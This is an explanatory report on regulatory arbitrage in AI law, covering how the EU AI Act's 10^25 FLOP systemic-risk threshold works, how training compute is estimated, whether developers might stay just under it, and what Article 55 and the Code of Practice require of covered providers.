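# Divergent national AI regulation and regulatory arbitrage: the EU AI Act, the US AI Action Plan and the other major powers

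## Regulatory arbitrage and the kinds of rule that invite it

In the summer of 2025 the European Union and the United States took opposite positions on regulating artificial intelligence. On 23 July the White House published its AI Action Plan, a programme for removing rules that might slow American developers. On 2 August the EU's AI Act began to apply to the makers of general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other companies build into their products. The models behind ChatGPT are a familiar example. The Act places the heaviest duties on the makers of the most capable models, which it calls models with systemic risk. A company that sells one model in both places therefore faces two very different bodies of law, and more if it also sells in China, South Korea, Japan or Britain.

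Differences of this sort give companies a reason to engage in regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging an activity so that a lighter set of rules applies to it, without giving the activity up. The word "arbitrage" comes from finance, where it means profiting from two prices for the same thing. In regulatory arbitrage, the difference is between two legal treatments. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, writes that it exploits the gap between the economic substance of a transaction and its legal or regulatory treatment.

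*Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) gives a simple tax example from the legal scholar Victor Fleischer. A company incorporates in Bermuda to save tax, although Delaware would be the best choice for corporate governance. Its business is the same either way, and Fleischer regards the choice as perfectly rational so long as the savings exceed the extra transaction costs.

A company can also engage in regulatory arbitrage without crossing a border. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes how Chrysler designed a small 2001 car to count as a light truck, a class with less burdensome environmental requirements in the United States. Lawyers call the Bermuda case jurisdictional arbitrage and the Chrysler case categorical arbitrage. AI law is open to both because some duties depend on location and others on how a model is classified.

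Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, traces the term "regulatory arbitrage" to discussions of offshore finance in the deregulation era and finds little agreement today on what it covers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it only for firms that relocate to avoid stricter rules. That usage leaves out a developer that stays where it is but keeps its model just small enough to fall outside a law.

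Regulatory arbitrage differs from evasion, which breaks a rule, and from lobbying, which tries to get the rule changed, although the borders blur. Some conduct between lawful avoidance and evasion keeps to the letter of a law while defeating its purpose, which Yew and colleagues call "avoision". The border with lobbying blurs because a threat to leave is a good lobbying argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of the case for deregulating AI, reports one such threat, OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to jurisdictions with minimal oversight. Such a warning is decent evidence of what a company wants from legislators, but much weaker evidence of where the company will go.

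### Home, activity, market

Whether moving helps a company avoid a rule depends on what makes the rule apply to it. The main possibilities are where the company has its legal home, where it carries out an activity such as training a model, and where it sells the product.

Facebook's response to the EU's data protection law shows how a rule tied to where a company is based can fail. Facebook's Irish office had managed the data of 1.5 billion users, partly for tax reasons. Pollman recounts that before the law took effect, the company rewrote its terms so that its US headquarters, which was under less strict privacy law, would handle that data instead, even though the users had not moved.

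Copyright is the best AI example of a rule tied to an activity. Training a model on text or images involves copying them, and copyright law applies to copying in the place where it happens. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* (2024) explains that if a developer makes its training copies outside the EU, local law governs those copies, and later selling the model in the EU does not make them infringe the EU's rules on text and data mining.

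The EU AI Act's duties depend mostly on whether a product is placed on the EU market. Under *Article 2*, the Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models on that market, whether or not they are established in the EU. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time. The same article excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The place where a model is trained therefore does not by itself determine whether the Act's duties apply.

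Suppose a developer called Halden AI has its registered office in Lyon, trains its models in a data centre near Stockholm, and sells access to them in Europe and the United States. Suppose also that the EU had one strict rule of each kind and the United States had none.

| Halden's move | Rule for companies with an EU home | Rule for training in the EU | Rule for selling in the EU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
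| Moves its legal home to Delaware | Escapes | No help | No help |
| Trains its next model in Texas | No help | Escapes | No help |
| Stops selling in the EU | No help | No help | Escapes |
| Trains a smaller model, where the rule has a size limit | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes |

Halden can move its legal home or its training run without losing customers, though the move may be expensive. The rule on sales is harder to avoid, because the only geographical way to escape it is to stop selling in Europe and lose that revenue. A jurisdiction with a large market can therefore expect foreign companies to obey such a rule, while a small one has less bargaining power.

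Real statutes don't always fit neatly into the table. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and *Recital 106* extends that duty to any provider on the EU market, wherever the copying took place. This would turn an activity rule into a market rule. But recitals explain a law and do not themselves impose duties, and according to the same Wolters Kluwer article, this one goes further than the provision it supports. Yew and colleagues treat the point as open and think it leaves an incentive to train outside the EU.

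They find a gap on the market side too. The Act also covers foreign firms' AI systems (the products that companies build on models) when the systems' output reaches users in the EU. A firm could have an employee outside the EU read the output and make the decision, then argue that only a human decision reached the EU. Nobody knows yet whether that argument would work.

### Training compute, FLOP and open weights

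The last row of the table needs a measure of size, and regulators in both the EU and the United States have used training compute. An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training repeatedly adjusts them using a body of data. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the usual kind of arithmetic step, performed during training.

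Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. It is often confused with speed because chip makers advertise FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, an AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, reaching 10^25 FLOP, the threshold above which the EU presumes systemic risk, would take roughly a thousand such chips running for a year. Reaching 10^26 would take ten thousand chips for the same period.

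Regulators worry about what a model can do, but they use training compute as a threshold mostly because they can get the figure early. A developer can estimate compute before training starts and calculate it before release, whereas it cannot test the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. Outsiders, such as the companies that rent out the chips, can check the figure. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold spares small firms. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and recommend it as a first filter to pick out models for closer inspection.

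Heim and Koessler also think a compute threshold is hard to game, because training with less compute generally produces a weaker model, which poses less risk. Yew and colleagues cite other work that calls compute thresholds gameable. The disagreement depends on how much ability a developer can add without adding much compute, and Heim and Koessler themselves acknowledge that the amount is not small. Better algorithms steadily lower the compute needed for a given level of ability, and improvements after the main training run can add as much ability as five to twenty times more training compute would.

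How developers release their models also affects how fully they can withdraw from a market. Many keep a model's weights, its trained parameters, on their own servers and sell access, so they can block users in a given country. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them. The developer can forbid use in Europe in the licence but cannot recall copies already downloaded, so withdrawing has less effect. Open release can also reduce a developer's legal duties. The AI Act waives some requirements for general-purpose models released under a free and open-source licence, except those with systemic risk. Yew and colleagues expect some firms to claim the open-source label while withholding documentation or restricting access.

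### Four responses to a stricter rule

A developer that faces a stricter rule in one market may comply there. Otherwise, it can stay under a threshold to avoid the heavier duties, withhold a product from that market, or release it there later. It can also locate its training, testing or headquarters elsewhere, or press the government for different rules.

Staying under a threshold and placing activity elsewhere are plainly arbitrage. Withholding a product from a market is a partial case, because the developer keeps the product but gives up some customers. Pressing for different rules is lobbying, which is persuasive partly because developers can threaten to withhold products or leave.

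Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, writing for the competition-policy site ProMarket, model these choices as a game in which governments regulate, companies comply or evade, governments decide how hard to enforce, and companies may finally withdraw from the market. They note that Google and Meta withdrew from China rather than apply its censorship laws. The game can also end in the Brussels effect, in which companies adopt the EU's rule everywhere because separate versions cost too much. They cite Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C chargers as an example.

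They also suggest that the US turn against AI rules in January 2025 could encourage companies to shift operations to America. They infer this from a stylised model, not from evidence that any company has moved. In June 2025, Yew and colleagues found little documentation of companies working around the AI Act and relied on precedents from other fields.

### From 2023 to late 2026

The United States had a compute threshold in force before the EU did. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers to notify the federal government of training runs above 10^26 operations, report how they protected the model's weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) observed in *From Principles to Rules* that these duties covered only systems more advanced than any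 that then existed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so no federal reporting threshold remained when the EU's duties began to apply that August.

Legislators kept using the 10^26 threshold after the order ended. A 2026 Utah bill, HB 286, used it to define which developers the bill covered, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. The bill died in the state senate after the White House opposed it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, uses the same threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

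The main dates run as follows.

- July 2023: Leading US developers made voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
- October 2023: President Biden signed the order with the 10^26 reporting threshold.
- May 2024: The EU finally passed the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August.
- January 2025: President Trump revoked the 2023 order and ordered the drafting of an AI Action Plan.
- February 2025: The AI Act's first eight bans, on practices such as social scoring, took effect, as the European Commission's *AI Act* page records.
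- 1 July 2025: The US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- 23 July 2025: The White House published the AI Action Plan.
- 2 August 2025: The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply.
- 11 December 2025: President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws.
- 20 March 2026: The White House asked Congress for what it called a "minimally burdensome national standard".
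- 14 May 2026: Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the state's 2024 AI Act. The new law relies on notices, and a privacy group complained in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) that it drops many safety and testing requirements.
- 23 July 2026: Two members of the House, one from each party, introduced the FRONTIER Act. It included preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, for several duties on AI developers.
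- 27 July 2026: The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, entered into force.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, thought that the states might still move faster than Congress on AI.
- 19 November 2026: Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor, released an outline of a rewrite under which more protective state laws would survive.

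*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported at the start of December 2026 that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law.

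## How the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold picks out models

Under the EU AI Act, training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption that it belongs in the systemic-risk class. The provider can rebut this presumption, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold to the class. The more likely a successful rebuttal or a Commission designation is, the less a developer gains by keeping a training run below the threshold.

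### Articles 51 and 52, step by step

The EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent (Commission's *Article 51* page, consolidated text as of 27 July 2026). The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them.

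A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model crosses the threshold, or after it becomes known that it will, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets this requirement. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Because developers allocate chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate total compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the provider should notify the Commission within two weeks, possibly months before the model exists. The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method. A provider whose estimate falls short must keep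 a running total during training and after release.

Along with the notice, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it carries the burden of proof. Its best argument is probably that the model is weaker than the leading ones, which it can support with benchmark results or forecasts. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a highly capable model safe, because it regards safeguards as part of what the Act requires after classification. The provider's duties continue until the Commission tells it that the argument has been accepted, and the provider has to notify again if the facts change substantially.

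The Commission treats "most advanced" as a level of ability that changes over time. It also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold. Suppose Halden AI, the invented developer from the previous section, trains a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP while its largest competitors use fifty times as much. Halden has to notify the Commission, but it has a reasonable case for leaving the class. That case gets stronger each year that the frontier advances while the threshold stays the same.

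The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria for designation, as given in Prighter's copy of *Annex XIII*, include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, the kinds of input and output, and the training compute, which can be estimated from cost, duration or energy use. The European Commission's questions and answers on general-purpose models also list capability evaluations, the number of users, scalability and access to tools. A designated provider must comply from the moment it learns of the decision. It can ask for a reassessment after at least six months, and only if it has new reasons.

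If a model crosses the 10^25 FLOP threshold and its provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk and fine the provider. The provider's duties then date back to when the model crossed the threshold. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date.

A provider that trains a model with just under 10^25 FLOP has no duty to notify the Commission, however capable the model is, so the Commission has to find it on its own. This gap matters a lot for arbitrage. Read literally, Article 51 covers any model with high-impact capabilities, even below the threshold. But the Commission planned to specify the tests for such capabilities in a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that it can adopt itself. Until it does, it treats the compute threshold as the only trigger for notification, apart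 from a rule on modified models. A Commission planning note suggests that the tests are not imminent: LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists the systemic-risk criteria among the items that the Commission moved down its agenda.

### What counts towards the total

The Commission uses a second, much lower number to decide whether a model is a general-purpose model at all. The indicator in its guidelines is training compute above 10^23 FLOP combined with the ability to generate language, or to generate images or video from text. That much compute is typical for a model with one billion parameters trained on a lot of data. The guidelines list eight unnamed models of roughly that size, with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, that were trained with 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission changed the figure after a public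 consultation. Its earlier list of examples had included smaller research models from universities and non-profits, which it later decided the Act should not cover.

The 10^23 FLOP figure is an indicator, with exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP, because it does one narrow task. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP still counts as general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks.

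For the 10^25 FLOP threshold, the Commission wants providers to count all the computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. The examples in the guidelines include computation beyond the main training run.

| Computation | Does it count? |
| --- | --- |
| Main training run and later fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
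| Training of existing weights that the developer merges in or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Training a parent model for distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs | No |
| Training helper models, such as those that score answers during training | No |

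Under the row on discarded samples, a developer that generates 100 examples with a model and trains on the best ten has to count the compute used to generate all 100.

Compute from any later changes the provider makes to a model also counts toward the threshold, because the Commission treats the model as the same one from the start of the main training run until the end of its use. A model can therefore cross the threshold after it goes on sale.

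A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For an original trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the cutoff is 10^25 FLOP. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other. The Commission chose a fraction because training on a given amount of extra data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one, so a fixed number would have treated the two unequally.

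If the original was a systemic-risk model, the European Commission presumes that the modified version is too, and the company that modified it must notify the Commission. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications reach the one-third mark today. Its *General FAQ* presents the high bar as a way to let most companies adapt models without taking on a provider's duties.

### Working the sum

The guidelines offer two ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the hardware:

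C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H their peak speed in FLOP per second, and U the share of that peak they achieve. One of the Commission's examples is an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. At a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Reaching 10^25 at the same rate would take about 18.5 million chip-hours, or about 2,100 chips running for a year. This is twice the figure in the previous section, which assumed the chips ran at full speed.

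The other method starts from the model. For large "dense" language models, which use all their parameters on every piece of text, the usual approximation is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the word fragments into which developers cut text. The six comes from the way training works. For each token, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards from the error to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

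Two models from 2024, both released before the EU's duties applied, show what the formula does. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is dense, with 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on almost as much text, 14.8 trillion tokens. But V3 is a "mixture of experts", which sends each token through only part of the network, and only 37 billion of its parameters are active at a time:

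6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

V3 comes out at a third of the threshold when P is the number of active parameters. Using all 671 billion parameters would give about 6 × 10^25, well over the threshold. The active count is the right one because the Act counts operations performed, and parameters that are idle for a given token add none. The Commission's guidelines restrict the short formula to dense models for this sort of reason. For other designs, the guidelines' method is to multiply the number of operations in each full training step by the number of steps.

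Rearranging the formula gives the amount of training text at which a model of a given size reaches 10^25 FLOP. This is a quick way to check whether a newer open-weight model meets the threshold, if its developer publishes its size and the amount of training text.

| Active parameters | Training tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP |
| --- | --- |
| 37 billion | 45 trillion |
| 50 billion | 33 trillion |
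| 100 billion | 17 trillion |
| 405 billion | 4.1 trillion |

A mixture-of-experts model with 50 billion active parameters can thus be trained on twice as much text as Llama 3.1 405B was and stay under the threshold, even if it has well over a trillion parameters in total.

These sums cover only the main training run, but other compute also counts and can push a model over the threshold. Suppose Halden plans a dense model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, which takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP. It then uses a finished version of the model to generate 3 trillion tokens of private synthetic data, at two operations per parameter per token, which adds 6 × 10^23. Training on the best trillion of those tokens adds another 6 × 10^23. The total is 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, so Halden has to notify.

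### How many models are above the line

Outsiders have to estimate the training compute of closed models. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), a critique of compute-based rules, collects estimates of 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 5 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini 1.5. So the threshold was a little below the compute used to train the leading models of 2023 and early 2024, which is roughly where it should be if it is meant to catch "the most advanced models".

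The threshold has since become lower relative to the compute used to train new models. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, for the regulatory news service MLex, that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, had estimated with 90% confidence intervals that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. They also expected the yearly number of new models above each threshold to keep rising.

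Kumar and Manning then tried a moving threshold, set at one-tenth of the largest training run to date. Their median forecast is that a steady 14 to 16 new models a year would exceed it from 2025 to 2028. By contrast, a fixed threshold written for a handful of frontier developers gradually covers companies well behind them, which have the most to gain from staying small.

### Do developers stop just short?

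To detect people avoiding a higher tax rate, economists look for bunching, which is an excess of tax returns just below the income where the rate starts and a shortage just above it. The same test could work for training runs. If developers were deliberately avoiding the EU threshold, there would be an excess of models between about 8 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP and a shortage just above 10^25. This pattern should appear only after the EU had settled on its number, and mainly among models whose makers want to sell in Europe. If models not offered in Europe bunched in the same place, something else would be causing it.

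There are very few models to count, so chance is hard to rule out. Suppose researchers had figures for 40 models between 3 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25, evenly spread on a logarithmic scale. About four would fall between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25, and about four more between 10^25 and 1.25 × 10^25. If the researchers instead found seven below the threshold and one above, that would be suggestive, because chance alone would put at least seven of the eight below it only about 3.5% of the time. Moving one model across the threshold, to make the split six and two, would raise the equivalent figure to about 14%.

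Compute estimates are inaccurate enough to put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. The Commission accepts figures accurate to within 30%, so a provider could honestly report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that used 1.04 × 10^25. Outsiders' estimates of closed models are presumably worse. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, like the United States under its former reporting rule, relies on self-reported figures from developers, with no independent technical means of checking them.

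Official data would be of limited help, because notifications cover only models above the threshold. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, can ask other providers for their technical documentation, which must describe the computing resources used, according to the European Commission. But providers of free and open-source models below the threshold are exempt from this documentation requirement, and they make many of the models that would be interesting to place relative to the threshold.

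Even a clear pile below 10^25 would have other possible explanations:

- Cost. Training compute is expensive, and many companies will stop where their budget does. This should produce a smooth decline in the number of models as compute rises, with no special dip at 10^25.
- Chip shortages. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. A company with a limited cluster can produce runs that cluster around whatever its chips can do in a few months, and that might happen to be near 10^25. The pile should then follow the company's hardware and move when it gets more.
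- Better algorithms. These lower developers' totals for reasons that have nothing to do with law, and they shift models downwards across the whole range.

These explanations fit DeepSeek V3 better than avoidance does. It was trained with a third of the threshold compute, and a developer aiming for the largest model it could train without the extra duties would have used much more. Llama 3.1 405B used nearly four times the threshold. Neither case is much evidence of how developers have behaved since August 2025, when the duties began to apply.

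The rest of the scheme also limits the incentive to stay below the threshold. A developer that does so gives up some capability and can still face designation if its model turns out to be powerful or popular, while one that goes slightly over can ask to leave the class. The leading companies have little reason to consider staying below, since competing at the frontier takes far more than 10^25 FLOP. The temptation is greatest for mid-sized developers approaching the threshold for the first time. Governments have so far tried to help them by moving the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany were pushing for a higher number to ease the burden on local firms.

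Researchers have catalogued lawful ways to build a highly capable model while staying under a training-compute threshold (Ansari, 2026, *Beyond Training*). This shows that avoidance is possible, but not whether anyone has done it for legal reasons. Deliberate bunching at 10^25 FLOP remains unproven, and the compute figures alone probably couldn't prove it, because they are rough and cover so few models. Planning documents, or a developer's account of why it stopped a training run where it did, would be much better evidence.

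### The dispute over compute thresholds

Some critics say the 10^25 FLOP threshold has become too low, because ordinary models now pass it. Others say it is too high, or that training compute is the wrong thing to measure, because smaller models can be dangerous.

*Data-Centric AI Governance* makes the second complaint, arguing that models trained with fewer resources on smaller datasets can set a capability frontier, and that rules based only on FLOP may fail to control the models that worry regulators. Recital 111 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, sets the fairly demanding standard that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risks.

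How serious this objection is depends on the threshold's purpose. A threshold meant to catch every model above a fixed level of danger becomes steadily less effective as algorithms improve, so it ought to be lowered over time. The objection has less force if the purpose is to catch the most advanced models, because the leading developers also benefit from better algorithms and generally still use the most compute. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities points to this second purpose.

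Heim and Koessler, who defend compute as a first filter, examine alternatives such as direct tests of capability, estimates of risk, and "effective compute", which adjusts the raw total for improvements in algorithms. Each is more closely tied to what regulators care about, but none is as easy to obtain early. The Act uses compute first and lets the Commission designate exceptions, which works only if the AI Office finds them.

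A newer objection is that the threshold leaves out the computation a model does when it is used, called inference. A model can often give better answers if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts at a problem, but this work doesn't add to its training total. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari compares the EU threshold, the revoked US order and Britain's emerging voluntary code, and finds that none of them attaches a duty to inference. He suggests that an ability which would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that does more work per question. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but if the gap is anywhere near that size, a model could be far below the EU's threshold and still perform like one far above it.

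Ansari considers training thresholds a worthwhile pre-screen but insufficient on their own. The EU can also partly reach such models by other means, since the Commission can consider capability tests and access to tools when deciding which models to designate. Once a model is in the class, its provider has to keep assessing its risks throughout its life, including those arising from how people use it. The EU has no automatic trigger based on inference compute. Writing one would be difficult because a developer can plan and total up a training run, while inference happens in many separate requests, often on computers the developer does not control.

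The argument that the threshold is too low is based on how fast training compute grows. Ansari's hardware paper cites an estimate that the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in about 20 months. Bertuzzi observed in April 2026 that the threshold reflected technology from two and a half years earlier. Frontier training compute would have grown about 32-fold over that period at the same rate.

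Article 51 requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts amending the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and it lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons. It sets no formula or timetable, so the Commission decides when a change is necessary.

The Commission has been considering a change to the threshold. Its Joint Research Centre convened outside experts from September 2024 to June 2025, and one of the six resulting reports covers training compute thresholds (European Commission, 2025). In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission would brief member states that September on plans for an update. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported revising the number. The Commission preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law. According to LexisNexis, a review of the threshold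 was among the Commission's priorities for 2026 by February of that year. Two months later, Bertuzzi found that the Commission still had not committed to an update.

The obvious change would be to raise the threshold to 10^26, the number that US states and South Korea use. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues, who developed a method for measuring and updating the EU threshold, recommend that figure together with periodic reviews. The reviews matter more than the figure, because Kumar and Manning forecast that dozens of models will have passed 10^26 too by the end of 2028. Raising the threshold would free companies just above 10^25 from the extra duties, but it would give companies approaching 10^26 the same reason to stay below the threshold.

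A threshold that moves with the largest training run would keep the number of covered models small. Developers would find it hard to plan a model to stay just under the threshold, because a competitor could raise it while their own run was in progress. They would dislike this uncertainty, since they could not know in advance which duties a planned model would carry. Regulators would also need reliable figures for the largest run in the world, which they don't have. The Digital Omnibus left the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and no delegated act changing it seems to have followed by late November.

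## What the EU requires of systemic-risk models and how it enforces it

A developer that keeps a model out of the systemic-risk class mainly avoids Article 55 of the AI Act. Articles 53 and 54 apply to general-purpose models above and below the threshold, with some exemptions for open-source releases. The benefit of staying below the threshold therefore depends on what Article 55 requires and whether the Commission enforces it.

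### The duties in Articles 53 to 55

Article 53 gives every provider of a general-purpose model four tasks:

- Write technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, keep it up to date, and hand it to the AI Office on request.
- Give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do.
- Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect copyright holders' opt-outs from text and data mining.
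- Publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

Under Article 54, a provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there. The representative checks that the documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

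Article 55 adds four duties for providers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming), and assess and reduce systemic risks that could arise from its development, sale or use. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from theft and attack. Among the systemic risks, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions cyberattacks, manipulation of people, AI that escapes human control, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

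Free and open-source release removes some of these duties, but only below the systemic-risk class:

| Duty | General-purpose model | General-purpose model, free and open-source | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical documentation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, for providers based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
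| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public training-data summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the open-source exemption, a provider must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model. The Commission's guidelines rule out licences that limit use to research, forbid commercial use or cap the number of users. Meta's Llama licences required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, so they would not qualify under these guidelines. A provider that charges for the model can also lose the exemption.

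Suppose Halden AI, the invented developer from the earlier sections, publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP under a permissive licence. Halden needs only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. If further training takes the total past 10^25 FLOP, all the duties in the last column apply. Some of them may be harder for Halden than for a competitor with a closed model, because Halden cannot recall its model if it later discovers a dangerous ability.

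### Following the Code's safety and security chapter

Article 55 contains little detail on how to do any of this. That detail is in the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53, and a much longer chapter on safety and security corresponds to Article 55. Signing is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

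Suppose Halden signs, then notifies the Commission that its next model will exceed 10^25 FLOP. Within four weeks it has to adopt a safety and security framework, which describes how it will judge and control the risks of its models. The framework defines risk tiers, mostly by what a model can do, and describes the safeguards each tier requires. It also sets trigger points during development, such as certain amounts of training compute, when Halden will run lighter tests. Halden sends the AI Office an unredacted copy.

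Before release, Halden does a full risk assessment. It must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks specific to its model. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how harm could occur, tests the model for the relevant abilities, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It then compares the result with its risk tiers, leaving a margin for error. If the risk is unacceptable, Halden must not release the model as it stands. It can add safeguards, such as filtering the training data, monitoring use or giving access only to vetted customers, then repeat the assessment.

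Halden generally has to bring in independent outside evaluators too, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or a proper search finds nobody qualified. Here the Code is stricter than Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires evaluation and adversarial testing but doesn't specify that outsiders do it. A provider that has not signed the Code could reasonably contest the requirement. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, nevertheless describes outside testing of very capable models as an obligation of the Act itself, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

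Under a separate security commitment, Halden names the attackers it intends to withstand, including outside groups and its own staff, and protects the unreleased weights against them. The commitment does not apply to a model weaker than one whose weights anyone can already download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

By the release date, Halden must send the AI Office a model report explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report on time. It must update the report when the risks change materially, and at least every six months for its most capable models.

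After release, Halden monitors how people use the model and reports serious incidents. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm, counting from when Halden learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | First report due within |
| --- | --- |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
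| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Much of the cost of this work is fixed, so it burdens a mid-sized company more than a leading one. The largest developers already had safety frameworks before the Code. A company approaching 10^25 FLOP for the first time may have to do all of this work from scratch, which is a stronger reason to stay below the threshold than the paperwork under Article 53.

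### Signatories, xAI and Meta

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. The Commission's first list, in August 2025, also included Microsoft, IBM, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and several small European firms, but no Chinese developers.

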